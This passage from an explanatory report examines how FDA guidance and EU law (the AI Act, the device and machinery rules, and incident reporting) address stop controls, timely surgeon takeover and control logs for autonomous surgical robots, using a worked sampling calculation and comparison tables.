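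Manufacturers normally validate critical tasks by watching representative users perform them in simulated conditions. The 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. That is often enough to expose a confusing alarm or a badly placed pedal, but not to find the few surgeons who respond much more slowly than the rest. If 5% of surgeons are too slow, the chance that a test of 15 includes none of them is:

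0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

The robot would therefore have a 46% chance of passing without anyone seeing a late takeover. A manufacturer would need to test 59 surgeons for a 95% chance of including at least one who is slow. The surgeons would also know they were being tested, so they would probably be more alert than a supervisor halfway through an ordinary operation.

### What industry and patient groups asked for

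RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance and align the draft with other guidance. They also want answers about animal testing and evaluation by simulation.

According to Targeted News Service, two trade associations for device makers asked for a more risk-based approach. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, in a letter dated 23 November, also asked for less prescriptive guidance, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted clearer expectations on cybersecurity and training.

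These headline requests don't cover stop controls or control logs, but they could affect takeover. A single latency limit would be easy for hospitals to understand, but the same delay might be harmless in a biopsy and dangerous beside an artery. A risk-based limit would suit both situations, as long as the manufacturer had to publish and justify the figure. The question about simulation is at least as important, because nobody can ethically cause bleeding in a patient to test how quickly a surgeon takes over.

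Surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The fiscal year ends in September 2027, so final guidance could appear before then.

### The workshop on autonomous and remote robots

At a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA considered the robots excluded from the draft. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience to help the agency judge benefits and risks. According to the page, federal agencies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI", which may affect searches for FDA documents.

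According to Medmarc, the programme included terminology, technical considerations and future policy. Terminology could determine which robots a rule covers. For example, if the FDA set takeover requirements for Level 4 and above, they would apply to bone-milling robots under Gumbs and colleagues' grading but not under Lee and colleagues'.

RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorized more than 50 robotic systems, and that advances in several fields have sped up the development of their autonomous capabilities. The workshop was for discussion and could not set requirements. There is no sign yet that it produced a proposed takeover test or log format.

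### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 6, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent body's assessment before sale. Surgical robots normally need that assessment.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

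- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This is probably the closest any general law comes to requiring what a supervising surgeon needs, but it leaves the hardest design choices open. It doesn't define a safe state, so the manufacturer has to decide whether a clamp should hold or release. A surgeon also can't reverse a cut, so the power to override a surgical robot is useful only if the surgeon can use it before the instrument reaches the tissue.

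Article 14 also sets no time limit and doesn't require hand controls. A robot like TSolution One, which the surgeon can stop but not steer, could therefore comply if the surgeon can safely finish the operation with conventional instruments.

Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would struggle to show that it had done this if its supervising surgeon had never rehearsed a takeover.

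### What the AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk, monitor its operation and track its performance after sale. The Act doesn't list the events a surgical robot should record.

In the invented log of the bleeding artery, the takeover request and the halt would almost certainly count as relevant events. It is less certain that the robot would have to record who controlled each instrument or the confidence score on the surgeon's screen. A manufacturer might store every software fault but not enough information for a reviewer to tell who was moving the hook. By contrast, UN Regulation 157 lists the control transitions that an automated car must record.

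Article 19 requires manufacturers to keep any logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of hospitals. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to cover complications that appear late, such as a narrowed bile duct.

Manufacturers and hospitals have to keep only those logs that are "under their control". If a robot uploads its detailed log to the manufacturer and the hospital can't open it, the duty to keep that log probably falls on the manufacturer alone. Article 21 lets authorities obtain logs from the manufacturer on a reasoned request, but it gives no such right to the hospital or the patient.

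The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, may also help an injured patient. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason not to lose or withhold a control log.

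### When the duties reach surgical robots

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed that date to 2 August 2028. It set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for other high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Most of these duties will not apply to robots already on the market by the August 2028 date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Hospitals could therefore keep using older robots for years without the log that Article 12 requires. A software update that let a teleoperated robot perform a step by itself would probably count as a significant change.

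The Act also applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Its introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act would cover SRT-H, which learned from demonstrations, if a company sold it in the EU. It might not cover a bone-milling robot that follows a preset path, even though that robot removes tissue without the surgeon's hands on the tool and the surgeon needs a stop button for it as much as for SRT-H.

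The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise medical device law could change these requirements again. It would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission would have to take those duties into account when writing more detailed rules under device law. If the EU adopts the proposal in that form, the requirements for a stop button and a log will depend on when the Commission writes those rules and what it includes in them.

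### Stop and safety requirements that already apply

Robots sold in the EU before 2028 still have to meet the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking account of users' training and the conditions they work in. They must also limit the risks from a single fault. If a patient's safety depends on an external power supply, the robot must have an alarm that signals a power failure.

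Under the same regulation, a device that is also a machine must meet EU machinery requirements where these are more specific than device law. Machinery law generally requires an emergency stop that halts a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt. A manufacturer could defend a stop that leaves a clamp closed on an artery, because opening the clamp would create an additional risk.

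A new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires machines whose behaviour evolves and that operate with varying levels of autonomy to be able to record data on safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year. It is uncertain how far this would apply to surgical robots, because medical device law applies machinery requirements only where they are more specific than its own. The recordings are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so they may not help a hospital investigate an injury.

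### Reporting injuries and near misses

Incident reporting rules already apply to surgical robots at every level of autonomy. The table shows the main deadlines, which run from when the manufacturer or hospital learns of the event.

| Report | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days | 15 days |
| Manufacturer, death | 30 days | 10 days |
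| Manufacturer, urgent threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |
| Hospital, death or serious injury | 10 working days | Depends on national law |

The EU's 10-day limit also covers an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health. In the United States, hospitals report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, but usually report serious injuries only to the manufacturer.

An injury can be reportable even if the device did not malfunction. The US rules cover harm to which poor design or user error contributed, and the EU rules cover use errors that result from a device's ergonomics. If the bleeding in the invented case was serious, it could be reportable in both places, even though the robot worked as its designers intended.

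Regulators are less likely to learn of a takeover that prevents an injury. Suppose a surgeon halts a robot 1 mm from an artery and finishes by hand. A US hospital has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause serious injury if it recurred, but it may decide that the software misjudged the tissue and did not malfunction. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to serious harm, but the manufacturer again makes the initial judgement.

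Neither system requires a count of all takeovers. A regulator that received 20 reports of failed takeovers couldn't tell whether surgeons had tried to take over 100 times or 100,000. Manufacturers could calculate the total from control logs and include it in the performance data they already have to collect after sale.

The EU rules also give evidence some protection. A manufacturer must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Reinstalling the software and erasing the log without informing them first would probably breach that rule.

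### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Means to stop | Proof that surgeons can take over in time | Control log |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review today | The FDA assesses each robot's design | Human factors testing is the likely route, with no set time limit | No general requirement |
| FDA draft guidance, for teleoperated robots | Covers latency and motion control | Covers training, but teleoperation involves no takeover from the robot | Not among the main topics Kelly lists |
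| EU device and machinery law today | Emergency stop where machinery requirements apply | Manufacturers must reduce use errors, with no set time limit | No specific requirement |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Stop button or similar procedure leading to a safe state | Hospitals must assign competent, trained people, with no timed test | Automatic event log, kept for at least six months, with no list of control transitions |

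All four are weakest on proof that surgeons can take over in time. A regulator could require the manufacturer to state how long the surgeon has to take over at each automated step, then show how many surgeons did so in time, with the slowest included in the results. This would improve the evidence without setting one time limit for every robot.
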